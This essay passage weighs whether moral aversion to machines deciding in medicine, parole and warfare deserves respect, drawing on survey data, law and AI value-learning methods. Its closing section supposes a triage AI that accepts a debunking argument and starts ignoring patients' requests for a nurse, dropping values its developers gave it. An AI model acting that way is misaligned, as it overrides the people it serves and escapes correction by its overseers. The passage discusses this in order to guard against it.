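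In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) agrees that learning probably shapes moral intuitions more than he once thought. But learning produces good intuitions only if the examples are representative and the feedback rewards the right things. Someone who learns to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly on a frozen lake in Manitoba. Learned habits can also outlast their purpose. A hungry rat trained to press a lever for food sometimes keeps pressing it even after being fed until it wants no more.

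Railton accepts these limits, so the two mainly disagree about how often moral intuitions run into them. How often intuitions about machines do so depends on who has them. A nurse who has worked with hospital software for ten years has seen it succeed and fail with real patients, and if she feels uneasy about HealthComp, the hospital should find out why. Someone who knows medical software only from the news has a skewed sample, because newspapers report on patients whom software harmed but seldom on those it saved. Even the nurse's experience may not be enough to justify relying on her intuition. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply to Railton, argues that philosophers who rely on an intuition must still give reasons to trust it, however sophisticated the learning behind it.

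The bioethicist Leon Kass asks for much less justification. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, published in 1997 soon after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, he opposed human cloning partly because it revolts people. He admits that revulsion is not an argument, but says that in crucial cases it is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that reason cannot fully put into words. Few people could fully explain what is wrong with eating human flesh or with incest between consenting adults, and Kass thinks this gives them no reason to doubt their horror. He also denies that people recoil from cloning because it is new.

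Someone could defend the aversion to machine deciders in the same way. Participants who struggle to say why CompNet shouldn't decide on parole might be noticing a wrong that nobody has described well. Kass is right that an intuition can be sound before anyone can explain it, as the lawyer's was. But an intuition that nobody can explain could also be a prejudice, and Kass gives no clear way to tell sound intuitions from prejudices.

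### How repugnance has fared as a guide

McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, point to cases in which widespread repugnance was a bad guide. Many people were once repelled by interracial marriage. In 1912, a British member of parliament who opposed votes for women called women campaigners' use of force "little short of nauseating". Kass himself found licking ice cream in public repugnant, as well as in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Millions of families have since had children through IVF, and most people no longer find it disturbing.

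Repugnance has also helped people see real wrongs. In 1788, British campaigners against the slave trade published a diagram of the ship *Brookes*, showing captives packed in rows on its decks. The picture horrified many people who had heard respectable economic arguments for the trade, and their horror was a better guide than the arguments. McConnell and Kennett give a related example from fiction, though the feeling is compassion rather than repugnance. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and can think of no reason not to, but he helps Jim anyway because he feels for him.

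These examples can't show how often repugnance is right, because people choose them to make a point and judge them by present moral views. They do suggest asking what the feeling responds to. The readers of 1788 responded to the suffering in the picture, whereas opponents of interracial marriage reacted to couples who harmed nobody. Valerie Curtis, a disgust researcher quoted in BioEdge (2025), similarly thinks society should heed some moral disgust but overrule disgust at outsiders.

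Machines don't fit neatly on either side of that line. A ban on marriage insults a couple, but refusing to let HealthComp decide doesn't insult the program, so the aversion lacks one of the worst features of past prejudice. Still, patients may die if the program would have decided better. In vitro fertilisation is probably the closest precedent, because it was a medical technique that disturbed people before they had seen its results. By contrast, feelings about cloning have changed slowly. McConnell and Kennett cite polls in which opposition fell only from about 90% to 80% over 15 years, though few people can have had any experience of cloning that might change their minds.

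Kass accepts that reason can sometimes overrule repugnance. He thinks surgeons are right to overcome their natural horror of cutting into a body when the patient's life is at stake. This makes it hard to reject HealthComp because of repugnance alone, since the benefit to patients might justify overruling that feeling too.

### How much an intuition should change our minds

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the dispute more precise. What matters is how much likelier the intuition is if the moral reason is real than if it is not. This is the likelihood ratio:

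ratio = P(intuition, if the reason is real) / P(intuition, if it is not)

The rule uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds after considering the intuition equal the odds before considering it multiplied by the ratio.

Suppose that you are considering whether HealthComp would wrong Jason by deciding on his operation. From other arguments, you put the probability at 0.30. You then learn that most people find the program unacceptable. You think there is a 90% chance that most people would feel this way if it did wrong him, and a 30% chance if it didn't. The ratio is 3, and the calculation is:

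- odds before: 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43
- odds after: 0.43 × 3 = 1.29
- probability after: 1.29 / (1 + 1.29) = 0.56

Now a debunker convinces you that novelty and films would make most people object whether or not HealthComp wronged anyone. The second chance rises from 30% to 90%, the ratio falls to 1, and the probability stays at 0.30. Partial debunking has an effect in between:

| Chance of the aversion if the reason is real | Chance if it is not | Ratio | Probability that the reason is real |
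|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 9% | 10 | 0.81 |

A successful debunking argument returns your confidence in a conclusion to what it was before you counted the intuition as evidence. If the other arguments had already convinced you that HealthComp would wrong Jason, you would still be convinced.

By the same rule, a thousand people who share an intuition may provide little more evidence than one. If two people reached the same intuition independently, each with a ratio of 3, the combined ratio would be 9 and the probability would rise to 0.79. But if both got it from the same film, the second person's intuition would add almost nothing. Agreement between people with very different experiences of machines is therefore stronger evidence than a large majority in a survey of people who have watched the same films.

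A pattern of reactions can be more informative than a general dislike. Films might make people object to machines everywhere, but they wouldn't obviously make people object less when a named doctor can overrule the program. If people did object less in that case, it would be some evidence that they cared about accountability. We would still need a moral argument that accountability matters, but few people doubt that it does.

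Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely. To estimate how people would react if HealthComp really wronged Jason, you need some idea of what the wrong would be and how easily people would notice it. The estimate already involves a moral view, so Berker's objection applies here too. The calculation is most useful for finding out where two people disagree. They may start from different probabilities, or disagree about how likely the aversion would be if nothing were wrong.

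### A world where machines already decide

Some of the aversion may come from status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord define as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They describe a survey that asked California electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with a reliable supply and 58% of those with an unreliable one chose to keep what they had. Fewer than 6% of either group chose the other group's combination.

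Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing a quantity would have bad consequences, we ask whether decreasing it would be bad too. If they say yes, they have to explain why the present level happens to be best, which would be quite a coincidence for a quantity that could take many values. In Bostrom and Ord's example, many people think that raising human intelligence would make society worse, but hardly anyone wants to lower it.

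For machines, the quantity could be the share of a hospital's decisions that programs make. We can ask someone who opposes any increase whether the hospital should remove the software that already adjusts pacemakers and sounds alarms. If they say no, the reversal test requires them to explain why the present share is right. They may have a good reason, such as that present software handles only routine adjustments, while new programs would decide whether to risk a child's life. Bostrom and Ord also accept that the burden of making a change, or the risk that it goes badly, can justify keeping things as they are.

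A more revealing version starts in a world where programs have decided on operations like Jason's for thirty years, and 95% of the patients have done well. A hospital now proposes to let doctors decide instead, with an expected success rate of 75%, because doctors can feel compassion and explain themselves to the family. Many parents would probably ask why twenty more children in every hundred should have a bad outcome for that. If someone would reject the change to doctors in that world and also the change to programs in ours, the direction of change seems to be influencing their judgment.

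But the parents in the imaginary world may also have a status quo bias, in favour of programs. To measure it, researchers could randomly assign readers to a world where doctors decide or one where programs do, with equal success rates in both, and ask whether the hospital should switch. If most readers in each world wanted to keep the system they had, as the electricity customers did, that would point to status quo bias. If most readers in both worlds wanted doctors to decide, status quo bias could not explain the preference.

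The burden of switching might still affect their answers. Bostrom and Ord address this with a second test. In their scenario, a poison in the water supply threatens to lower everyone's intelligence, so people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and intelligence will rise unless somebody adds more poison. Hardly anyone would add it, which suggests that higher intelligence is not bad in itself.

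In a looser version for machines, an illness leaves doctors unable to make these decisions for ten years. Hospitals switch to HealthComp, pay for the change and learn to work with it. Then the doctors recover. If people wanted to keep HealthComp, the cost and uncertainty of switching might explain much of their original objection, although by then they would also be used to the program. If they wanted the doctors back despite the trouble of another change, they would need some other reason, such as a belief that parents are entitled to have a person decide.

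We can't use the reversal test to check whether that belief is correct, because the test concerns only whether a change would have good or bad consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord leave open the possibility that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. If a prisoner has a right to have a person decide on his parole, he would have it even in a country where computers had refused parole for a century.

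## Reasons to respect an aversion that may be mistaken

Suppose HealthComp would wrong nobody by deciding on Jason's operation, and his mother is mistaken to think it would. The hospital may still have good reasons to let a doctor decide. If she finds out that a program makes these decisions, she may refuse treatment for her next child or hold back information the staff need.

Reactions like hers can cancel out a program's advantage. In a hypothetical hospital that treats 1,000 children a year, the children do well in 96% of cases if the program decides, 94% if a doctor decides, and 20% if the family refuses treatment. If 5% of families refuse because of the program, 922 children do well (950 × 0.96 + 50 × 0.20), compared with 940 if doctors decide. The program gives better results only if fewer than about 2.6% of families refuse.

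A loss of trust does this damage even if it rests on a mistake, but the loss may not last. The hospital could publish the program's results, and families might come to accept the program. Hiding it would be a poor solution, because families who found out later would have good reason to distrust the hospital.

People may also have a right to a say in how institutions treat them, even when their views are mistaken. If a town votes to keep an old bridge, engineers can't replace it just because a new one would be better. A parole board uses the public's authority, so the public has some claim to choose who sits on it. But the board's decisions mostly affect prisoners, and if a human board were much more biased than a program, the majority's preference for people would be a weak reason to make prisoners put up with that bias.

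### Whether public revulsion makes a weapon disrespectful

If Sparrow is right that convention partly determines what counts as disrespect, public revulsion at killer robots helps to make them disrespectful. Dean (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect*, reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. If a type of action violates conventions about respect, that is a moral reason not to do it.
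2. Developing and using autonomous weapons violates a widespread convention that whoever takes a life must personally acknowledge it.
3. So there is a moral reason not to develop or use them.

Dean grants the second step for the sake of argument but thinks the evidence for it is weak. In the 2013 survey that Sparrow relied on, 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, but nobody asked them why. They may have been pacifists, for example. Human Rights Watch did ask for reasons in a 2021 survey. About 61% of respondents opposed the weapons, and 66% of those opponents said that machines that kill would cross a moral line. That is about 40% of all respondents, and a person can believe in a moral line without feeling revulsion.

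Purves and Jenkins object to the first step because they think a convention deserves respect only if it has a sound moral basis. One of Dean's examples seems to support them. A country at war asks its enemy to send only soldiers of northern European descent, because it considers other races unworthy opponents. The enemy has no reason to comply. But suppose the country instead asks its enemy to use bullets without copper, because its people believe that copper contaminates the soul. If other bullets work equally well, Dean thinks the enemy has some reason to use them, even though the belief is a superstition.

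Dean does not offer a rule that separates the two requests. One plausible difference is that granting the first would insult the soldiers it excludes. Leaving copper out of a bullet would insult nobody, and neither would respecting the aversion to autonomous weapons.

Dean distinguishes two kinds of respect to decide how much weight such requests deserve. Following a convention shows symbolic respect. Many moral theories also recognise a deeper respect for persons, which is the basis of duties such as saving lives. Dean thinks symbolic respect matters because it expresses this deeper kind, which usually takes priority when the two conflict. For example, in a society that forbids touching strangers with the left hand, a rescuer should still use both hands to pull a stranger out of a burning car. Dean concludes that public revulsion is a real but fairly weak reason against autonomous weapons,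 and does not obviously outweigh saving lives or self-defence.

A weak reason can decide a choice when there are no reasons on the other side. If an autonomous weapon and a crewed one were equally accurate, equally cheap and equally safe for the soldiers using them, public revulsion at the autonomous one would be enough reason to favour the crewed one.

The copper example also suggests a problem with the surveys. The people who ask for other bullets are the ones who would be shot, but a survey of Americans mostly measures the feelings of people whose own army would use the weapons. If convention determines whether a death disrespects the person killed, the conventions of the people under attack should matter at least as much as those of the attackers.

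### The public conscience in the laws of war

The laws of war already give the public's moral feelings a role. The Martens clause, named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference, covers cases for which no treaty provides. Under the version added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, established custom, the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants in such cases.

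*Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, describes campaigners' argument that using autonomous weapons against the public's wishes would violate the Martens Clause. Lawyers disagree about what the clause does. On a modest reading, it only means that customary law still applies where no treaty does. On an ambitious reading, public conscience alone can make a weapon illegal. Even on the modest reading, public conscience can be a reason to negotiate a new treaty, and it has helped bring about negotiations on other weapons.

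Campaigners against autonomous weapons rely mainly on polls as evidence of what the public conscience dictates. In a 2018 Ipsos poll of 18,795 people in 26 countries, 61% opposed the weapons (*Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Human Rights Watch (2019) used the result to call for a ban. But 50% of Indian respondents supported the weapons and 37% opposed them, so the poll probably did not measure a conscience shared by the whole world.

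Some campaigners rely more on the aversion itself than on any legal argument. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, suggests that "almost universal repugnance" could drive a movement against autonomous weapons. According to the essay, the ban would rest on a new principle, which nobody claimed to have proved from existing law or philosophy. Yet the essay accepts an exception for guns that shoot down incoming missiles, because people often can't react in time. Even a committed opponent of these weapons will apparently set the principle aside when following it would leave people defenceless.

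In August 2026, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross warned in a joint statement that the world was close to "crossing a moral red line", according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026). They did not ask for a complete ban. On 21 November, member countries of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, with two years to do so.

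About 100 countries wanted the rules on killer robots to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not, and the agreement leaves the question open, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Any one of the convention's 128 members can block a decision (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). So widespread moral concern put the subject on the agenda but could not settle the outcome while a few military powers were opposed.

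### How stable the public conscience is

If a few extra facts can reverse the public's view, it is hard to say what public conscience dictates. Rosendorf and colleagues tested this with 999 Americans. Participants imagined a UN-backed force that suspects insurgents are training in a Nigerian village. Its commander can send a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous one whose program chooses the target. Either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents, and some groups read how the two risks compared.

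| Stated risk of hitting civilians by mistake | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| None given | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | about 66% |

The last three figures are calculated from the odds ratios that Rosendorf and colleagues report.

Part of the initial aversion was a belief that the autonomous drone would make more mistakes. A separate group of 300 people estimated the chance of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But about 87% of participants still preferred the pilot when they read that the risks were equal. As with Dr. Jones and HealthComp, the forced choice may exaggerate this preference, but doubts about the autonomous drone's accuracy don't easily explain it unless people disbelieved the figures.

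Most people let greater accuracy outweigh this preference, much as Dean recommends. About a third did not, and making the piloted drone's risk much higher rather than somewhat higher had no reliable effect. Those who did not may have a principled objection, or they may not have believed the numbers.

Rosendorf and colleagues also told some participants in an equal-risk group that military officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. This did not reliably increase support for the autonomous drone. The test resembles the comparison between a hospital that accepts liability for HealthComp and one that doesn't. The result counts against the view that accountability is the main concern, but participants may have assumed that officers would be held accountable for the strike anyway.

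In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 71% saw no difference in dignity between death by a piloted drone and death by an autonomous one, but 41% thought that killing by a computer program was less ethical. The aversion seems to have a moral element that many people don't describe in philosophers' terms, such as dignity.

The effect of accuracy extends beyond Americans. The same team and Anja Dahlmann ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about errors, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*.

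Opposition to AI weapons can also weaken when a rival is building them. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39% supported it, but opinion shifted when the question supposed that another country was developing them (Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025)). The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports on a talk by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who had earlier found that opposition weakens when the weapons are more useful than the alternatives. He said that moral qualms "go away" once adversaries are developing and deploying them.

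The qualms may still have been sincere. Someone can wish that no country had nuclear weapons and still want their own country to have them if its enemies do. A treaty that bound every country would remove that reason for wanting them. So this evidence weakens the case for one country giving up the weapons on its own more than the case for an international agreement, provided countries could detect cheating.

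Researchers also dispute whether such experiments measure conscience at all. Charli Carpenter, who ran the 2013 survey, criticised Horowitz's experiment in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous…* (2015) argues that questions about a particular use of a weapon can bias a survey about whether the weapon itself is permissible. A person deciding how to stop insurgents may be thinking mainly about the insurgents, but a general question about killer robots leaves people to imagine the mission, the error rate and the alternative for themselves.

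Some of the aversion looks stable. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from decision support to fully autonomous lethal force. Autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who opposed it on principle did not broadly oppose the other uses, which suggests a fairly specific objection rather than a general dislike of military technology.

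### When deference is a mistake

Aversion to interracial marriage was once widely shared and caused real distress, but deferring to it harmed people who had done nothing wrong. In the early 1980s, a Florida court took a white girl away from her mother, whose new husband was black, partly because other people's prejudice might hurt the child. The US Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984). It accepted that the prejudice was real and might affect the girl, but held that "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give [private biases] effect".

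An aversion deserves no deference if the only way to honour it is to treat someone as inferior, no matter how upset people are. The aversion to machines can be honoured without treating anyone as inferior.

The case for respecting a possibly mistaken aversion is weaker when someone else bears the risk. Suppose a pilot misidentifies the target in 8% of strikes and an autonomous drone in 4%. Over 1,000 strikes, insisting on pilots means 40 more attacks on the wrong people. Voters in the country that sends the drones may feel better about using pilots, but the villagers who die had no say in the decision. Similarly, an adult who accepts a slightly higher risk to have a human surgeon is risking their own life, but a parent who makes that choice for a child is risking the child's. An unexplained feeling is less able to justify a risk to others as that risk grows, including the risk that regulators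 could cause deaths by keeping safer driverless cars off the road.

An aversion also deserves more respect if people keep it after learning the relevant facts. If someone opposes a drone only because they think it kills more civilians, when it actually kills fewer, honouring their opposition works against their own aim of protecting civilians. It would be better to give them the figures. The preference that remains when accuracy is equal deserves more respect, and so does one that people keep after direct experience. Good Authority reports that in Carpenter's survey, members of the military and veterans opposed autonomous weapons even more than civilians did. They know more about combat than most people, although they may also see the weapons as a threat to their profession.

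Because aversions to new technology can fade, a rule that defers to one should have a review date. For example, a legislature could require that humans make parole decisions for five years, then look at how both parole boards and programs have performed before deciding whether to renew the rule, so that it doesn't just preserve a habit.

### Consent, opt-outs and a human final say

Institutions can often accommodate people who object to machines without banning the machines for everyone. Since 2018, for example, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if the person explicitly consents, if a contract requires it, or if a law with suitable safeguards allows it. If the decision rests on consent or a contract,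 the person can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

People can use this right without proving that the machine decided badly, so the law gives some weight to the wish for a human decision. The right also serves other purposes, since a human review can catch errors and discrimination. The rules are stricter for health data, which generally require explicit consent or a specific law. In the European Union, HealthComp probably could not have decided on Jason's operation on its own, because nobody could reach his parents to ask for consent.

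The word "solely" could have made the right easy to avoid, since a company might have an employee approve whatever the program recommends. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole by ruling that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But in 2025 Britain loosened its version of the rule to allow more automated decisions with safeguards, and that November the European Commission proposed clarifying that companies may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

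The EU's AI Act regulates how AI systems are designed instead of giving each person a right to refuse them. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to assess offenders, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers need to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and be able to overrule or stop it. The Act set most of these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The Act does not cover military systems.

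Asking for consent respects people's wishes most directly, but consent means little if refusing leaves them without treatment or a loan, so an opt-out works better when there is a good alternative. In the hospital with 1,000 patients, suppose the 50 families who would have refused the program can have a doctor decide instead. Then 959 children do well (950 × 0.96 + 50 × 0.94), more than if the program or the doctors decided for everyone. But doctors who make only 50 such decisions a year may lose their skill, and a long wait for a doctor could push families into accepting the program. When the gap in results is large, a hospital also has reason to limit what parents can refuse on a child's behalf.

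Giving a human the final say covers people who can't choose for themselves, and gives a prisoner someone to persuade. It improves results only if the human has time to consider each case and is right more often than wrong when overruling the program. To save time, a parole system could require this step only for refusals.

The people a weapon might strike can't consent or opt out, so the only safeguard available to them is for a human to have the final say. ThePrint reports that a draft text in the Geneva talks calls for "context appropriate human judgment and control". For a planned strike on a building, that could mean an officer has time to check recent images and can call off the attack. For a gun defending a ship against a missile seconds away, it may mean only that a person decides when to switch the gun on and where it may fire.

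## How an AI system can learn and weigh values people cannot put into words

No nurse or official can check everything a program does, so the program itself has to take account of what people value. That is difficult when people can't say what they value, or can't say why.

### Judgments without reasons

Moral dumbfounding is holding to a moral judgment while being unable to give a reason for it. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reports an experiment in which an interviewer told people about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once while on holiday. They use two forms of birth control and keep it secret, and the story makes clear that it does them no harm. The interviewer rebutted the reasons people gave for condemning it, pointing out, for example, that the birth control rules out inbreeding. Most people still insisted that Julie and Mark had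 done wrong. In *Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, Haidt writes that many eventually admit they have no explanation and say they "just know it's wrong."

The final sample was only 30 people, and later researchers doubted that they lacked reasons. Haidt and his colleagues had written the story to be harmless, but that didn't guarantee readers would believe it was. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Royzman and colleagues argued that people had reasons which the interviewer's rebuttals didn't address. Once the team accounted for participants' beliefs about harm and the standards they judged by, their estimate of the rate of dumbfounding fell to about zero. They also found that an interviewer could manoeuvre people who had such reasons into looking dumbfounded, and that these people later took back what they had said.

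People can also follow a principle without being able to state it. In 2006, Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser gave people pairs of dilemmas that differed in one respect and asked them to explain why they had judged them differently. Most could state the principle that causing harm by acting is worse than causing it by failing to act. Far fewer could state the principle that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect, although their judgments fitted it. Some noticed that they had objected more to harm involving physical contact, but said that contact shouldn't matter. In *Our multi-system moral psychology* (2010), Cushman, Young and Greene describe how findings like these challenged the older view that moral judgments come from conscious reasoning.

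So when someone can't explain a judgment, an AI system shouldn't conclude that there is no reason behind it. A chatbot is in much the same position as Haidt's interviewer, except that it never tires and may argue better. If a patient stops defending her wish for a human doctor after ten minutes of debate with a chatbot, this shows only that she lost the debate, and she may want the doctor again by the evening.

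### Which judgments to match

People may judge a human and a machine differently, so even developers who knew exactly how people judge a case would have to decide which judgments their system should match. A value fork is a case in which people think a machine should act differently from a human in the same situation. For example, the philosopher Markus Kneer wrote in the abstract of a seminar at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development (2025) that we might want a person in a dilemma to respect certain moral rules, but want an AI to do whatever produces the most good overall.

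Kneer distinguishes whether people judge humans and machines differently from whether they should. Some differences seem justified. A father at a house fire may save his own child before two strangers, but a rescue robot has no child to favour. Other differences may only reflect a stereotype of machines as calculators.

People don't always want machines to maximize total benefit. In experiments by Kneer and Juri Viehoff on sharing out scarce resources, people were more likely to want an AI than a human to put fairness ahead of total benefit. In the rescue experiments in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, people wanted a robot to put innocence ahead of the number of people saved. They thought better of a robot that saved two people than of a robot that saved one only when the victims were all equally innocent or equally to blame. A developer who had studied only people's judgments about runaway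 trains might conclude that people want robots to save the greatest number, and so build a rescue robot that people thought unjust.

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, added a third set of judgments, about the people who design the machine. They had 1,002 American adults each judge one of four versions of the runaway mine train story from Malle's studies of blame. In the story, diverting the train kills one miner and saves four.

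| What participants judged | Said it was permissible | Said it should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman diverts the train | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot diverts the train | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot programmed by the company's engineers diverts the train | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers program a robot to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants didn't reliably judge the repairman and the robot differently, so there was no value fork of the usual kind. But fewer accepted the sacrifice when the story mentioned the engineers. The evidence for this is moderately strong. On whether the sacrifice was permissible, the programmed robot scored reliably below both the repairman and the plain robot (p = 0.03), while the result for the engineers was borderline (p = 0.05). On whether it should happen, both versions with engineers scored reliably below the plain robot but not below the repairman.

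Chen and Xie offer two explanations. Programming a robot sets a standing policy, which people may find worse than a single desperate choice. Or people may object to giving a machine such a task at all. When participants explained their answers, 12.4% of those who judged the programmed robot said that robots lack moral agency or shouldn't make such decisions, compared with 7.6% for the plain robot and 5.6% for the engineers. That fits the second explanation for the programmed robot, but it doesn't explain why people judged the engineers more strictly. Researchers could test the first explanation by having the engineers send the robot an instruction for this one train only. If approval returned to about 71%, that would suggest people object to the policy.

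The result makes it hard for developers to decide which judgments to use. Participants could have worked out that the robot had designers without being told, but those who thought about the engineers were considering something true and relevant that the others may have overlooked. Developers therefore have a reason not to ignore the difference, even if the wording caused it. A company that programs a robot is setting a policy, so if it has to pick one set of judgments, those about the engineers seem the best match for its decision.

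In this case the choice would make no difference to a robot that followed the majority, because most people in all four groups favoured diverting the train. It would matter where opinion is almost evenly split. How researchers phrase the question also matters. Of the 333 participants who called the diversion impermissible, 89 still thought it should happen. They may have felt that saving four lives was necessary but still wronged the man who died, and a system that recorded only one of their answers would misrepresent their view.

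### Five ways to learn a value nobody has stated

Suppose a hospital wants a triage program to learn from its nurses. Among patients with the same symptoms, the nurses see those who are frightened and alone a little sooner, and those with strong foreign accents a little later. They have never noticed either habit. If someone pointed out both, the nurses would probably defend their kindness to frightened patients and be ashamed of how they treated patients with accents.

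The program could learn from the nurses' choices through inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers people's goals from what they do. This captures values nobody has stated, but it would treat both habits as things the nurses care about, because a record of choices doesn't distinguish kindness from prejudice. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, writing for Google DeepMind (2020), warns that the preferences people reveal can be irrational, misinformed or malicious. People who live with poverty or discrimination may also lower their hopes to avoid disappointment. Patients who are used to being ignored may stop complaining, and a program that learned from complaints would classify them as content.

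Developers can also ask people to compare two answers or actions and train a system to produce the kind they prefer. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, suits things that people can recognise but not describe. Dale and Saad describe a program that learned to do a backflip from about a thousand judgments of which of two attempts looked more like one. In the hospital, raters could compare two ways of ordering the same patients. Written notes that didn't mention accents would give them less opportunity to be biased. But the notes might also leave out that a patient was frightened and alone, and then the raters couldn't respond to that with kindness.

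Another approach is to predict people's verdicts on particular cases. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested this by asking language models from 2024 and 2025 which of two patients should get a kidney, in 14 cases that earlier researchers had put to people. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Like most people, the models generally chose younger patients and lighter drinkers. But some models chose the patient with fewer dependants, whereas most people chose the one with more.

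The models' answers also varied far less than people's. People picked the less popular patient 17% of the time, while the models, which answered every question 60 times, did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. That comparison is a little unfair, because the human answers came from many people, and a single person might also be consistent over 60 attempts. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option, which is more worrying. Further training on a small number of human decisions brought the models closer to people's choices and made them more willing to express indecision, though they still didn't match people's uncertainty well.

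Even a perfect prediction of people's judgments would reproduce their biases. Some people favour lighter drinkers because they think heavy drinkers are partly responsible for their illness, and others think this punishes people for an addiction. Predicting the majority's verdict does not show which side is right. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, points out that if finding the correct moral theory is like finding the correct theory of physics, a popular vote would produce a "folk morality" no more accurate than folk physics.

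A hospital could instead ask its staff for principles and build the program to follow them. Somebody would surely propose treating patients equally whatever their accent, so this method deals well with prejudices that people would disown. But it would miss the staff's habit of seeing frightened patients sooner, because they haven't noticed doing it. Language-model developers use a version of this method called constitutional AI, in which a written set of principles guides the model's training. According to MINT's summary of *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that where reasonable people disagree, constitutional AI, human feedback and crowdsourcing all fail to give enough reason to think that the system's answer is correct, or to give the system a political right to impose it.

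The remaining method is to ask what people would endorse on reflection. Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024) propose a detailed version in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*. Researchers would collect moral intuitions, defined as judgments people make quickly and hold with confidence, in experiments designed to reduce bias. For instance, they might warn participants that the wording of a problem can sway them, or ask them to consider the opposite answer. Philosophers and psychologists would then look for reasons that support the intuitions. If two opposing intuitions both had good reasons behind them and showed no sign of bias, the choice between them would be left to public debate and politics.

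This would probably keep the kindness and remove the prejudice. The nurses wouldn't have to justify their habit, because someone else could point out that being alone makes a long wait harder to bear. But it would also exclude sound intuitions that nobody can yet justify. Confidence is a doubtful test too, because although Cecchini and colleagues cite evidence that people's confident judgments are more stable, racists can also be confident for decades. The method also needs some prior view of which influences on a judgment are biases. Cecchini and colleagues accept this, and say that researchers in a liberal democracy must take some basic norms for granted, such as equal human dignity. Berker would say that the important moral reasoning happens when researchers decide what counts as a bias.

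These methods work better in combination. A program could learn from the nurses' choices, describe the patterns it found and ask the nurses which ones they stand by. This would reveal habits that nobody would have mentioned and let the nurses reject the ones they are ashamed of. It works for accents because the nurses already believe accents shouldn't matter, but it wouldn't settle the dispute about drinkers, since people on both sides are already aware of what they are doing.

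### When an AI system reads a debunking argument

A system that has learned people's values may later come across an argument that those values are mistaken. Suppose the triage program reads that films and unfamiliarity explain why people dislike letting machines decide. If it accepts this explanation, it might start ignoring patients' requests for a nurse.

Dale and Saad examine what developers could do about this, focusing on arguments from evolution. Hiding the arguments is unlikely to work, because a capable system could find them online or construct them itself. It might also notice the gap and infer that its developers were hiding good arguments. Training a system to accept every debunking argument would be worse, since anyone can invent one against almost any value. Training it to accept only the good ones requires examples, and experts disagree about which those are. A system could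 also draw the wrong lesson from a sound example. If it learned to reject prejudice against animals because that prejudice comes from tribal instincts, it might also reject people's special concern for their friends and families.

Teaching a system to distrust values because of where they came from creates another problem. Its own values came from people who evolved, who often reason badly, and who wanted it to behave in certain ways, so it could end up doubting everything they taught it.

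Dale and Saad conclude that developers should prefer systems that change their values too little, rather than too much, in response to such arguments. People can later correct a system that has kept a mistaken value, but a powerful system that has dropped a correct one may do irreparable harm before anyone notices. They suggest training a system to seek a person's approval before taking any high-stakes action, which seems easier than teaching it the right reply to every argument.

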